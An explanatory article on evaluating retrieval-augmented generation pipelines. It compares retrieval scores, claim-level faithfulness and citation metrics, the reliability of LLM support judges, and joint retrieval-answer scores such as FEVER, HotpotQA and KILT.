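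To test the score, the researchers built ten contexts for each question by drawing five passages at random from the retriever's top 25. Half of the contexts contained a relevant passage. They ranked the contexts by result, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers, and checked how closely each score reproduced this order. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which has the same scale as Kendall's tau, averaged over six models and five datasets:

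| Score | Average correlation with the result |
|---|---|
| nDCG | 0.54 |
| MRR | 0.54 |
| Hit rate | 0.56 |
| Precision | 0.58 |
| UDCG | 0.64 |
| UDCG with learned position weights | 0.64 |

The paper describes UDCG's advantage over nDCG as 36%, or ten points. Its results are 0.54 for nDCG and 0.64 for UDCG, which is a ten-point increase but only about 18%.

Precision, the share of passages in the context that are relevant, ignores order, yet it predicted answer quality better than nDCG in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. Learned position weights added almost nothing to UDCG, which is further evidence that order within the prompt is unimportant. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) also proposes a score that ignores order, but that score does not penalize distractors.

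The test favours scores based on relevance labels, because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the context contained a relevant passage. This is probably why the simple hit rate, which detects such a passage, did so well. UDCG's lead over precision is more informative. On one dataset, Natural Questions, precision averaged 0.55. Replacing yes-or-no relevance with utilities raised this to 0.58, and subtracting for distractors raised it to 0.61. UDCG treats the harm from distractors as proportional to their total distracting effect, which may be too simple, since *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) describes the effect as nonlinear.

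### Perfect ranking, imperfect answers

In another experiment, Trappolini and colleagues simulated a perfect reranker. They retrieved 25 passages for each of 5,000 questions and used relevance labels to put the best five in the prompt. At least one relevant passage was available for 87% of the questions, so a perfect generator would have answered 87% correctly and abstained on the rest. The six models answered only 72% to 78% correctly.

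Better ranking by relevance could not have recovered those missing 9 to 15 points. Choosing passages by utility instead raised correct answers slightly, to between 73% and 80%. It reduced wrong answers more, from 9–18% to 3–11%, mostly because the models abstained more often. This matters to an operator who would rather have the chatbot decline to answer than invent a number of days.

### Letting the generator label the passages

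*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) introduces **eRAG**, which evaluates retrieval without existing relevance labels. It gives the generator each retrieved passage separately and scores the answer against the reference. That score becomes the passage's label, and standard metrics such as precision or nDCG combine the labels into a retrieval score.

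On Natural Questions with BM25 as the retriever, precision based on eRAG labels correlated with answer quality at a Kendall's tau of 0.53. The highest correlation was 0.22 for scores based on the benchmark's own relevance labels, and 0.06 for scores based on labels from a 7-billion-parameter language model. eRAG was about 2.5 times faster than running the full pipeline, because its short prompts take less computation.

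In Trappolini and colleagues' test, however, eRAG's average correlation was 0.18, far below that of every score in the table. On one dataset it was negative for four of the six models. Several differences between the experiments help to explain the gap:

- **Relevance labels.** Salemi and Zamani's benchmark labelled whole documents, and they counted every passage of a relevant document as relevant. This is the same problem as crediting the handbook's page on parking, and it made the competing scores weaker.
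- **Comparison.** Salemi and Zamani compared different questions. If a generator already knows an answer, it gets the question right with any passage, which raises both the eRAG score and the quality of the final answer. Trappolini and colleagues compared different contexts for the same question, which removes most of this effect.
- **Generator.** Salemi and Zamani mainly used a model with 60 million parameters, tiny by current standards, which read 50 passages separately before combining them. This resembles eRAG's own procedure. Trappolini and colleagues put five passages in one prompt, as most pipelines do now.
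- **Scoring.** Trappolini and colleagues created eRAG's labels by measuring word overlap with the reference answer, which they call a weak estimate of quality. They also gave no credit for answers from parametric knowledge, while eRAG does.

The original results are therefore probably too favourable to eRAG and the later ones too harsh.

Both eRAG and UDCG score each passage separately. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Relevance: Utility-Centric Retrieval in the LLM Era* that a passage's usefulness can depend on the others in the prompt, for instance when it supplies a missing step. If a question requires comparing two dates that appear in separate passages, neither passage is enough on its own, and both may get a low score.

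Using the generator probably helps UDCG and eRAG predict answer quality, but it makes them poor evidence about which component is at fault. If an operator switches to a generator that reads tables badly, both scores will drop on any question whose answer is in a table, even though the retriever has not changed. UDCG also needs the generator's output probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

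A high correlation with answer quality can be a warning sign. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found that RAGChecker's claim recall correlated at almost 0.7 with human ratings of the answers. According to the paper, the score's ability to measure retrieval probably doesn't explain so strong a link.

### Covering the facts in a long answer

The experiments described so far mostly used questions with short answers. Samuel and colleagues studied longer answers in *Beyond Relevance*. They paired each of five retrieval methods with one of two rerankers or none, giving 15 search set-ups, and ran these in four pipelines. One pipeline searched once with the user's request, two wrote additional queries, and one searched repeatedly to fill gaps it detected. They then measured the share of nuggets that each answer stated with a supporting citation.

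The experiments used 19 complex requests for reports and 55 shorter questions, such as why trade-offs matter to a business's success. The table shows how strongly each retrieval score correlates with the answer's coverage of the nuggets, across all pairs of request and search set-up. The repeated-search pipeline ran only on the complex requests.

| Requests and pipeline | Alpha-nDCG | Subtopic recall | nDCG from relevance labels |
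|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, one query | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Complex, three queries | 0.35 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| Complex, ten queries | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Complex, repeated search | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| Short, one query | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Short, three queries | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Short, ten queries | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Ordinary nDCG gives full credit to repeated information, and for complex requests it has almost no correlation with how complete the answer is. It predicts completeness much better for short questions, probably because one very relevant passage often contains most of the answer. But even the highest correlation, 0.56, accounts for only about a third of the variation in coverage.

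Retrieval scores predict answer quality better when they are averaged over all requests for each search set-up. For complex requests in the single-query pipeline, the correlation between these averages and answer quality was 0.81 for alpha-nDCG and 0.85 for nDCG from relevance labels. Ordinary nDCG may therefore be good enough for choosing a retriever, even though it predicts answer quality poorly for individual requests. This comparison covers only 15 set-ups, many of which share components.

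Retrieval scores predict answer quality least well when a pipeline writes its own queries. BM25 without a reranker, the weakest set-up, had an alpha-nDCG of 0.35, while a combination of three retrievers and a reranker had 0.65. In the single-query pipeline, the stronger set-up raised answer coverage from 0.45 to 0.58. In the repeated-search pipeline, coverage was 0.49 with both. Such a pipeline can partly make up for a weak retriever by searching again. The retrieval scores also came from searches with the original request, not from the searches the pipeline ran.

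Better retrieval can even coincide with lower coverage. When Samuel and colleagues had a model write articles from videos of news events, alpha-nDCG correlated at −0.58 with coverage. They suggest that the model relied on information about the events from its training. This result may not mean much, because coverage varied by only about four points across the ten set-ups.

### Predicting which search gives the better answer

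Correlations over many requests partly reflect how difficult the requests are. Some topics are easy both to search for and to write about, which produces a correlation even if a better search would not improve the answer. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) removed this effect by comparing each system's nDCG@30 and answer quality with the average for the same request, using 11 retrieval systems and 18 requests from TREC 2025. They then tested whether the relationship held for a request left out of the calculation.

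All 60 linear models predicted answer quality worse than guessing the average would have. Stricter labels, which gave credit only to passages with evidence for an answer, did not help. This casts serious doubt on using nDCG to predict the quality of individual answers, but the test was small and did not include alpha-nDCG or subtopic recall, which might have done better on these broad requests.

The generator's prompt also affected the results. The researchers used either the original labels or the stricter ones to choose a retriever, then compared the resulting answers on other requests. With a standard prompt, choosing by the stricter labels did not improve the answers. With a prompt that asked for broader coverage, it raised the share of essential nuggets in the answers by 6 points according to one LLM judge and 3 according to another. A better retriever may therefore show no benefit unless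 the prompt encourages the generator to use the extra evidence.

Even a direct test of better evidence gave an unclear result. Ghosh and colleagues used a filter to replace weak passages with ones that contained more evidence, and compared this with replacing similar passages chosen at random. The better evidence raised the share of essential nuggets by 3 points when one judge model scored the answers, but made no difference when another model scored the same answers. The evidence had improved only modestly, so it is unsurprising that any effect on the answers was small and that the two models' scores differed on whether there was one. Human annotators found useful evidence in 14 of 15 passages that only the filter had kept, compared with 11 or 12 of 15 that only the random control had kept.

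### When "recall" means something else

Developers of vector databases use "recall" for a different quantity. Comparing a query with every vector in a large collection is slow, so many databases use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which checks only some of the vectors and may miss a few of the closest. In this field, Recall@k is the share of the k closest vectors that the index returns. It measures agreement with an exact search, not relevance, so an exact search always has a recall of 1, even if none of its results answers the question.

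Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, found that answer quality barely changed as this kind of recall fell from 1 to 0.4. They took the ten closest passages for each question and replaced up to six of them with the next closest, starting at rank 11. Llama 3.1 8B then answered from the resulting ten passages. On three datasets with human-written reference answers, the average grade from an LLM judge varied by at most 0.07 points out of 10.

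This does not show that missing evidence is harmless. The replacement passages were almost as close to the question as the originals, and at least four of the original ten always remained. Any of these passages could have contained the answer. When Naveed and colleagues removed the evidence itself, nearly every answer was wrong.

The study's measures might also have missed a real change. Grades averaged around 9 out of 10 at every level of recall, which suggests a lenient judge. Another measure, BERTScore, compares the wording of two answers, so an answer with the wrong year can score almost as well as the right one. The study didn't include a run with random passages or no passages, which would have shown how far the scores fall when retrieval fails. Without that comparison, the steady scores could reflect either a robust pipeline or insensitive measures.

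Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis propose replacing recall with a score based on how close the returned vectors are to the query. They report that this score follows answer quality much better than recall does. But their score stayed above 0.93 and the answer measures hardly changed, so the two would appear to agree whether or not the score predicts answer quality.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that an index can miss many of the closest vectors without losing useful information. An operator can check this by running an exact search on the test questions and comparing its relevance-based recall with the approximate index's. If the two are equal, a slower, more thorough index is unlikely to improve the answers.

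### Choosing a score for the task

No single score suits every purpose, and the best predictor of answers is not always the best tool for diagnosis.

| Task | Suitable score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failed searches for single-fact questions | Hit rate on the prompt | One passage with the fact is enough, wherever it appears |
| Finding failed searches for questions with several facts | Subtopic recall on the prompt, or the share of questions with every nugget found | Repeated facts earn no extra credit |
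| Testing a reranker | Recall at the cut-off, before and after reranking | Rank mainly decides what enters the prompt |
| Comparing retrievers on short questions | Average nDCG | It follows average answer coverage fairly well when the pipeline searches once |
| Comparing retrievers for long reports | Alpha-nDCG, with subtopic recall | Ordinary nDCG rewards repetition |
| Choosing passages for a fixed generator | UDCG, or precision if output probabilities are unavailable | Distractors can change the answer |
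| Tuning a vector index | Agreement with exact search, then relevance-based recall | A missed neighbour may not contain any evidence |

Precision can be misleading for single-fact questions. If only one relevant passage exists, a prompt with five passages cannot have a precision above 0.2. Cutting the prompt to one passage could raise precision to 1, but it also makes leaving out the relevant passage more likely. Precision is safest for comparing contexts of the same length for the same question.

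An operator can also test a retrieval score on their own pipeline by running two retrieval settings with the same questions, generator and prompt. If the score is useful, answers should improve on most of the questions where the score rose. Running each setting several times is advisable because a generator can give different answers from the same context.

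## Scoring how much of an answer its sources support

Retrieval scores assess only the passages given to the generator, so an evaluator has to check the answer claim by claim to find out how the generator used them. Many methods for doing this build on the score that *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced.

### FActScore, step by step

Min and colleagues asked language models for short biographies and measured how much of each one Wikipedia supported. Their automatic version has four steps:

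1. **Split the answer.** A language model breaks the text into atomic facts, which are claims with one piece of information each. Whole sentences would be too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.
2. **Retrieve evidence.** For each fact, a retriever finds five passages on the person's Wikipedia page.
3. **Judge the fact.** A language model receives the passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?"
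4. **Average.** A biography's score is its share of supported facts, and a model's score is the average over the biographies it wrote.

For an answer y and a knowledge source C:

f(y) = (facts in y that C supports) / (all facts in y)

FActScore = average of f(y) over the prompts that the model answered

The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source neither contradicts nor repeats itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a company's documents often don't. For example, a handbook and an old memo may give different numbers of days, and the number of days matters more than the name of the form.

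FActScore's average leaves out abstentions, so a model can raise its score by declining the hard prompts. The definition also has no penalty for short answers, but the official package's PyPI page, *FActScore*, describes a default penalty for answers with fewer than ten facts. The package doesn't detect abstentions unless the user turns that option on. Two published FActScores may therefore come from different calculations.

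### The results from 2023

The original results come from models that are now several generations old, but they show how the method behaves. Freelance annotators checked biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

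About 16% of the facts Perplexity gave were irrelevant to the prompt, often because it had copied search results that had little to do with the person. The published percentages show that these facts lowered its score just as unsupported ones did. Without the irrelevant facts, its score would have been about 85%.

An unsupported claim may still be true. Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, searched the whole web, and found support for three. The problem is probably worse where Wikipedia has less coverage. *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* found that no language model it tested gave reliable scores across languages, and that Wikipedia's limited coverage can distort the scores.

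According to the paper's abstract, the automatic estimator has an error of less than two percentage points. That is true only of the best variant for each model, and identifying it requires the human scores that the estimator is supposed to replace. The table shows the estimated FActScores.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
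| Small Llama model with passages and a word-probability check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

The two middle rows are the variants recommended on PyPI. Their scores correlate at 0.99 across 12 models, yet they score GPT-4 at 73.1 and 59.9. Either variant is adequate for ranking models, but its score for a single model can't be trusted.

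The Llama variant came close on two models partly because its errors cancelled out. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but it mostly erred in one direction, by accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support. Diagnosis depends on the individual judgements, so an accurate average is not enough.

FActScore has a small retrieval pipeline of its own, and some errors came from that search in step 2. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong judgements by ChatGPT and found that in 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact.

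### One answer checked against two sources

As published, FActScore measures factual precision by checking claims against Wikipedia, whether or not the model saw the relevant article. To diagnose a generator, the same procedure has to check claims against the exact context recorded in the log. This is also simpler, since the judge can usually read the whole context and doesn't need to search.

*Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* measures faithfulness mainly with passages known to be good as context, so any unsupported statement comes from the generator, not the retriever.

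Suppose an employee asks how parental leave works, and the chatbot's answer contains ten claims. The company changed its policy this year, but the retriever returned passages from the old version. The table shows whether those passages support each claim and whether the current handbook does.

| Claim | In the context? | In the current handbook? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New employees can take parental leave. | yes | yes |
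| 2. The leave lasts 15 days. | yes | no (20 days) |
| 3. The leave is paid. | yes | yes |
| 4. Employees qualify after six months. | yes | no (three months) |
| 5. The leave covers birth and adoption. | yes | yes |
| 6. Employees apply on a paper form. | yes | no (online) |
| 7. The manager approves the application. | yes | yes |
| 8. Both parents can take the leave. | yes | yes |
| 9. Parental leave does not reduce annual leave. | no | yes |
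| 10. Unused days carry over to the next year. | no | no |

Factual precision is 6/10, and faithfulness is 8/10. Three of the four incorrect claims (2, 4 and 6) accurately repeat the old policy, so the fault is in the index, which still contains the old version, or in the retriever, which ranked it above the current one. Stricter instructions to follow the context would not fix these three errors. An engineer who saw only the factual precision score would suspect the generator of inventing all four claims, and might rewrite its instructions or replace it.

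The faithfulness check instead flags claims 9 and 10, which the generator added. Claim 9 is true, so a stricter prompt would remove a correct statement along with the invented claim 10, the only one that fails both checks.

High factual precision with low faithfulness would suggest that the generator was answering correctly from parametric knowledge, as in the GDPR case.

The score also depends on the reference source. If we checked this answer against Wikipedia, almost every claim would be unsupported, because Wikipedia has nothing on the company's leave policy.

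### Rates per claim and per answer

Three figures in common use summarise the same judgements:

- **Average faithfulness** is the mean of the answers' faithfulness scores.
- **The unsupported-claim rate per claim** is the number of unsupported claims in all the answers, divided by the total number of claims.
- **The unsupported-claim rate per answer** is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

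For a single answer, the rate per claim is 1 minus faithfulness, so it is 0.2 in the example. Across several answers, the rate per claim can differ from 1 minus average faithfulness. Suppose one answer has two claims, one of them unsupported, and another has 18 claims, all supported. Average faithfulness is 0.75, because each answer counts equally. The rate per claim is 1/20, or 0.05, because the long answer contains 18 of the 20 claims. The rate per answer is 0.5, because one of the two answers contains an unsupported claim.

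The rate per answer rises with length even when the generator is no less careful. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with n claims has at least one unsupported claim with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, the formula gives 23% for five claims, 40% for ten and 79% for thirty. Errors tend to cluster, since one invented event often leads to invented details about it, so the rate per answer is lower than the formula predicts. But Min and colleagues found that later facts in a biography were less often supported than earlier ones, which makes long answers worse.

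The rate per claim is therefore better for comparing generators that write answers of different lengths. The rate per answer is closer to what users experience, because one wrong date can disrupt an employee's plans even if the answer's other nine claims are correct. The rate per answer needs to be reported with the average number of claims per answer.

None of these figures separates claims that contradict the source from claims that are absent from it. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), people checked 320 claims from model answers against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. When the source is the context, a contradiction suggests that the generator misread a passage, while an absent claim suggests that it used parametric knowledge or invented the claim, so recording which occurred is useful. RAGChecker,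 an evaluation toolkit, divides claims further.

### Citation precision and recall

When a pipeline cites its sources, an evaluator can also check whether each citation supports the sentence it accompanies. The TREC organisers give a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and calculate two scores:

Weighted precision = (total points) / (number of citations checked)

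Weighted recall = (total points) / (number of sentences in the answer)

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first is partly supported by its citation, the second is fully supported, and the third has no citation. Partial support counts as half, so the total support is 1.5. Precision divides this by the two sentences with citations, giving 0.75, and recall divides it by all three sentences, giving 0.5. Citations that don't support their sentences lower precision, and missing citations lower recall. The assessors check only the first citation of each sentence to save money, so the two scores are equal whenever every sentence has a citation.

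Citation scores and faithfulness scores can differ. If the generator takes the number of days from the third passage but cites the first, the claim is faithful but the citation is wrong. The fix is then to change how the generator attaches citations, not how it uses the passages.

The presence of a citation is poor evidence that a sentence is supported. In the 2023 biographies, 36.0% of Perplexity's supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

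A support score needs a measure of coverage beside it, because an answer can be well supported and still leave out most of the essential information. At TREC 2025, the run with the best human-judged support had a weighted precision of 0.84, but Upadhyay and colleagues report that its answers fully covered only 6% of the essential nuggets, the lowest of 20 runs. Its name, "no-llm-refined", suggests that it mostly copied text from the passages. The run that covered the most essential nuggets, 39%, had a weighted precision of only 0.36.

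### How the splitting changes the score

The number of claims in an answer depends on the person or method that splits it. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and got different FActScores. The average number of valid claims per biography, meaning claims that the original sentence supported, ranged from 20 to 42 depending on the method.

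They illustrate the problem with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so two details are false. The score for the sentence depends on the split:

| Claims extracted | Share supported |
|---|---|
| He was a mathematician. | 1/1 |
| He was a French mathematician. He was a philosopher and food critic. | 0/2 |
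| He was a mathematician. He was a philosopher. He was a food critic. He was French. | 2/4 |

The first split has low coverage because it omits both errors. The second has low atomicity because each claim combines something true with something false. A split can also lack coherence, meaning it contains claims that aren't in the sentence, and the splitter's error is then counted against the generator.

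Wanner and colleagues prefer the method that produces the most valid claims. That rewards coverage and atomicity, but it can also reward overlap. Song and colleagues found that an earlier method, SAFE, split a remark about Longwood House into four claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to its being one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. If the remark is true, it counts four times. *DecMetrics* (2025) measures completeness separately, as the probability that the extracted claims together support the original text. This measure would catch the omissions in the first split.

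Claims can also lose necessary context when they are extracted from a paragraph. FActScore's splitter extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. A judge reading a context about several actors could not know whose credits to check. Losing a condition is more dangerous because the resulting claim still looks complete. For example, "Part-time employees get ten days" may become "Employees get ten days", which the policy contradicts.

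One remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own. In *DnDScore* (2024), this raised FActScore by almost 13% without changing the number of claims. Song and colleagues instead give the splitter up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after. Either way, an operator comparing two generators has to use the same splitter for both, and should read a few dozen of its claims before trusting the scores.

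### Trivial claims, short answers and abstentions

Adding claims that nobody would dispute can raise an answer's score. *Core* (2024) points out that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would give a biography of Joe Biden perfect factual precision. Few generators are made to exploit this, but many restate the question or pad their answers. Adding ten trivial, supported claims to the parental-leave answer would raise its faithfulness from 0.8 to 0.9 without correcting anything. *Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and don't repeat others.

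Some judges may also respond to wording that has nothing to do with support. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tests for this by adding neutral phrases to summaries, including one saying that the summary agrees with the document. An operator can add similar phrases to a few answers, and if the scores rise, the judge is reacting to the added wording.

FActScore extracts every statement in an answer, including advice, opinions and comparisons, which then count as unsupported because no source could confirm them. VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing an event or a state in enough detail to check. Advice in a chatbot's answer, such as "It's a good idea to talk to your manager early", would therefore no longer lower the score. Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

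VeriScore also penalises short answers. If S is the number of supported claims and K is a target number of claims, then:

P = S / (all claims)

R = the smaller of S/K and 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

With K at 10, the parental-leave answer has a P and R of 0.8, so its F1@K is also 0.8. An answer with four claims, all supported, has a P of 1 but an R of 0.4, which lowers its F1@K to 0.57. Scoring a short answer lower may be reasonable for an essay, but an employee who asks for the number of days needs only one claim. Every abstention scores 0, even when abstaining is correct.

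The target K also varies between papers. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers they compare. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5, sets it to the median number of supported claims, which is never higher, so VeriScores from different papers are not directly comparable. For a retrieval-augmented pipeline, the share of nuggets covered is a better check on completeness because it depends on what the question requires rather than on how much other models wrote.

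*OpenFActScore* (2025) is a version of FActScore that uses open models instead of commercial ones, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version of VeriScore. VeriScore checks claims against Google Search results, so like FActScore it measures factual precision unless the operator replaces those results with the retrieved context.

An abstention such as "I could not find this information" contains no claim about parental leave, so its faithfulness is 0/0, which is undefined. Some programs might leave such answers out, and others might score them as 1. If a generator abstains on 40 of 100 questions and averages 0.8 on the rest, its reported faithfulness is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.88 under the second. Under the second rule, the chatbot that overlooked the leave policy would score 1 for its answer, even though the policy was in its prompt.

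Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of abstentions and the average number of facts along with FActScore. For diagnosis, the operator should group the abstentions separately, then split them according to whether the context contained the answer.

### How far to trust a support judge

People often disagree about whether the context supports a claim, even with the context in front of them. Song and colleagues had three people check the same 50 claims against search results, and all three agreed on 82% of them. In the 2023 biographies, pairs of annotators agreed on about 91% of facts, and most of the disagreements were over facts that were open to debate. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer called him an inventor in its title, but its text showed that somebody else had invented the metal detector decades before his patent.

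The largest comparison of human and model judges is *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025). It collected about 11,000 human judgements of sentences and their cited passages, from 45 runs on 36 topics. GPT-4o judged the same pairs, rating the passage's support for the sentence as full, partial or none.

When the human assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's label, they chose the same one in 56% of cases. Based on the label counts, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.33. Agreement rose to 72% when the assessors could see GPT-4o's label first, but some of that increase probably came from assessors going along with it.

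GPT-4o was much more lenient than the human assessors. It found no support in 18% of the pairs, while they found none in 35%, and it often chose partial support where they chose no support. With the TREC weights, its labels average 0.64 and theirs 0.53. The two sets of labels still produced similar rankings of the runs, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79.

The human labels were sometimes wrong. An independent person judged 537 of the pairs on which the assessors and GPT-4o had disagreed. In the from-scratch condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had missed support in the middle of a long passage, and others seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, or labelled a passage as partial support when it merely had the same theme.

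Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that language models can replace human judges of support. The study is limited evidence for this, because it relies on one extra judge, who rejected both labels in nearly a fifth of the from-scratch cases. It does show that agreement with a single human assessor is a poor measure of a judge's accuracy.

Agreement between two language models is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it might appear. On the same disputed pairs, Llama 3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o but −0.20 with the original assessors. The two models apparently share tendencies, such as favoring "partial support", so their agreement may just mean they make the same mistakes.

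A newer judge, GPT-OSS 120B, was also lenient at TREC 2025. On 17 requests, it ranked the runs much as the human assessors did but gave nearly every run a higher score. The increase varied widely. One run's weighted precision rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while another's rose from 0.49 to 0.80, which moved it from 21st place to sixth. This narrowed the gap between the two runs from 0.35 to 0.15.

Higher agreement figures often come from easier tests. *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (2026) reports that a judge with access to the source documents agreed with people on all 20 answers they had marked correct, but a judge that accepted every answer would have done equally well.

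*Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation* uses WikiEval, a set of 50 questions, each with two answers, one written with the context and one without it. To succeed on a question, a judge only has to give the answer written with the context the higher faithfulness score. One published judge, based on GPT-3.5, succeeds on 95% of the questions, but a simple measure of word overlap succeeds on 96%, with ties counted as successes in both cases. The test doesn't show whether a judge can find one unsupported claim among ten.

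A lenient support judge is especially harmful when paired with a good relevance judge. The relevance labels correctly show that the evidence was in the prompt, but the support score wrongly shows no unsupported claims, so neither result explains why the answer is wrong.

The judge's own parametric knowledge causes some of this leniency. In Min and colleagues' experiments, a model accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although a passage called him Canadian. In the extreme case, shown in the last row of the estimator table, ChatGPT judged without any passages and nearly doubled InstructGPT's score. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept true claims that are missing from the context, and these are the claims that show the generator answered from memory.

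An operator should have people label a random sample of claims as supported or unsupported, and add some true claims that the retrieved context does not contain. The judge's error rates on this sample show how much it overstates the faithfulness of the answers, and statistical methods can use those rates to correct the overall score.

### Support is not use

Even a perfect judge can establish only that a claim and a passage agree. The generator may still have written the claim from parametric knowledge, as in Wallat and colleagues' Berlin example. This can happen with or without a citation. The problem is common for public subjects. Thakur and colleagues note that their passages come from the web and were probably in the models' training data.

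A generator's answer is less likely to match private documents by coincidence, but it still can. In the parental-leave answer, claims 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 would fit many companies' policies, so a generator could produce them without using the passages. Claims 2, 4 and 6 are better evidence that it used the passages, because it would be unlikely to produce 15 days, six months and a paper form, all out of date, without the old policy.

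An operator can test whether the generator uses a passage by changing a detail in a copy of it, for example from 20 days to 23, and asking the question again with that copy. If the answer still gives 20, the generator did not take the number from the passage, even if its original answer appeared faithful.

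## Combining retrieval and answer results question by question

Suppose that in a test of 200 questions, the prompt contained enough information to answer 70% of them, and the pipeline answered 67% correctly. Although these averages are close, they don't show that the pipeline fails when the search fails. All the wrong answers could be to questions for which the prompt contained enough information.

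The pipeline failed on 66 questions, and the prompt lacked enough information for 60 questions. If the pipeline failed on all 60, only six failures can be attributed to the generator, and better retrieval is the obvious fix. But the pipeline might instead have answered all 60 correctly from parametric knowledge and failed on 66 others for which the prompt had everything it needed, in which case better retrieval would not help.

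If a share s of the questions had enough information and a share A were answered correctly, the share with both is between max(0, s + A − 1) and min(s, A), which here is 37% to 67%. To find the true figure, the operator needs a table with one row per question, showing what reached the prompt and what happened to the answer.

### Early joint scores

Fact-checking researchers were already joining the two results in 2018. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, built a set of 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. A system has to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and return the sentences that justify a "supported" or "refuted" label. The score gives credit only for both together:

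FEVER score = (claims with the right label and, where required, a complete set of evidence) / (all claims)

Only the first five sentences a system returns count, so it can't succeed by returning everything. The researchers' pipeline labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but gave both the correct label and the right evidence for only 31.87%.

A competition the same year showed how much two averages can hide. These results come from Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*:

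| System | Evidence recall | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State University | 47.12% | 50.12% | 43.42% |
| Organisers' baseline | 47.87% | 48.84% | 27.45% |

The first two columns are almost identical. Subtracting the last column from the second gives the share of claims that each system labelled correctly without complete evidence, which is 7% for Ohio State and 21% for the baseline.

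Ohio State's lead doesn't necessarily mean that it used evidence better, because more of its correct labels may have come from claims that required no evidence. These claims, labelled as lacking enough information, made up a third of the test set. A system that gave every claim this label would score 33.3%, well above the baseline. A joint score for a RAG pipeline has the same weakness if it mixes answerable and unanswerable questions.

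Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, took a more gradual approach. Their 113,000 questions each require several documents, and the researchers labelled the sentences that support each answer. A system gives an answer and names its supporting sentences. The answer has a precision P_A and a recall R_A, based on the words it shares with the reference, and the named sentences have a precision P_S and a recall R_S. The joint score multiplies them for each question before averaging over questions:

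P_J = P_A × P_S

R_J = R_A × R_S

Joint F1 = 2 × P_J × R_J / (P_J + R_J)

Suppose the reference answer is "20" and the system answers "20 days", citing one of the two supporting sentences. The answer has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, while the cited sentences have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Multiplying the two precisions and the two recalls gives a joint precision and joint recall of 1/2, so joint F1 is 0.5. *XHotpotQA* (2026) points out that this differs from the product of the two F1 scores, which is 0.44 here. Joint F1 is hard to use for diagnosis because a score of 0.5 may come from a wordy answer, a missing sentence or both.

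*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) returned to an all-or-nothing rule for 11 datasets that share one copy of Wikipedia. An answer earns credit only if the system also ranks a complete set of evidence pages at the top of its results. If the evidence consists of two pages, they must be the first two. The table shows the original RAG model's results on two datasets where a single page is enough. The last two rows are not in the paper but follow from the others by subtraction and division.

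| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence page ranked first | 59.5% | 48.7% |
| Correct answer | 44.4% | 71.3% |
| Correct answer and evidence page first | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| Accuracy when the evidence page was first | 55% | 78% |
| Accuracy when it was not | 29% | 65% |

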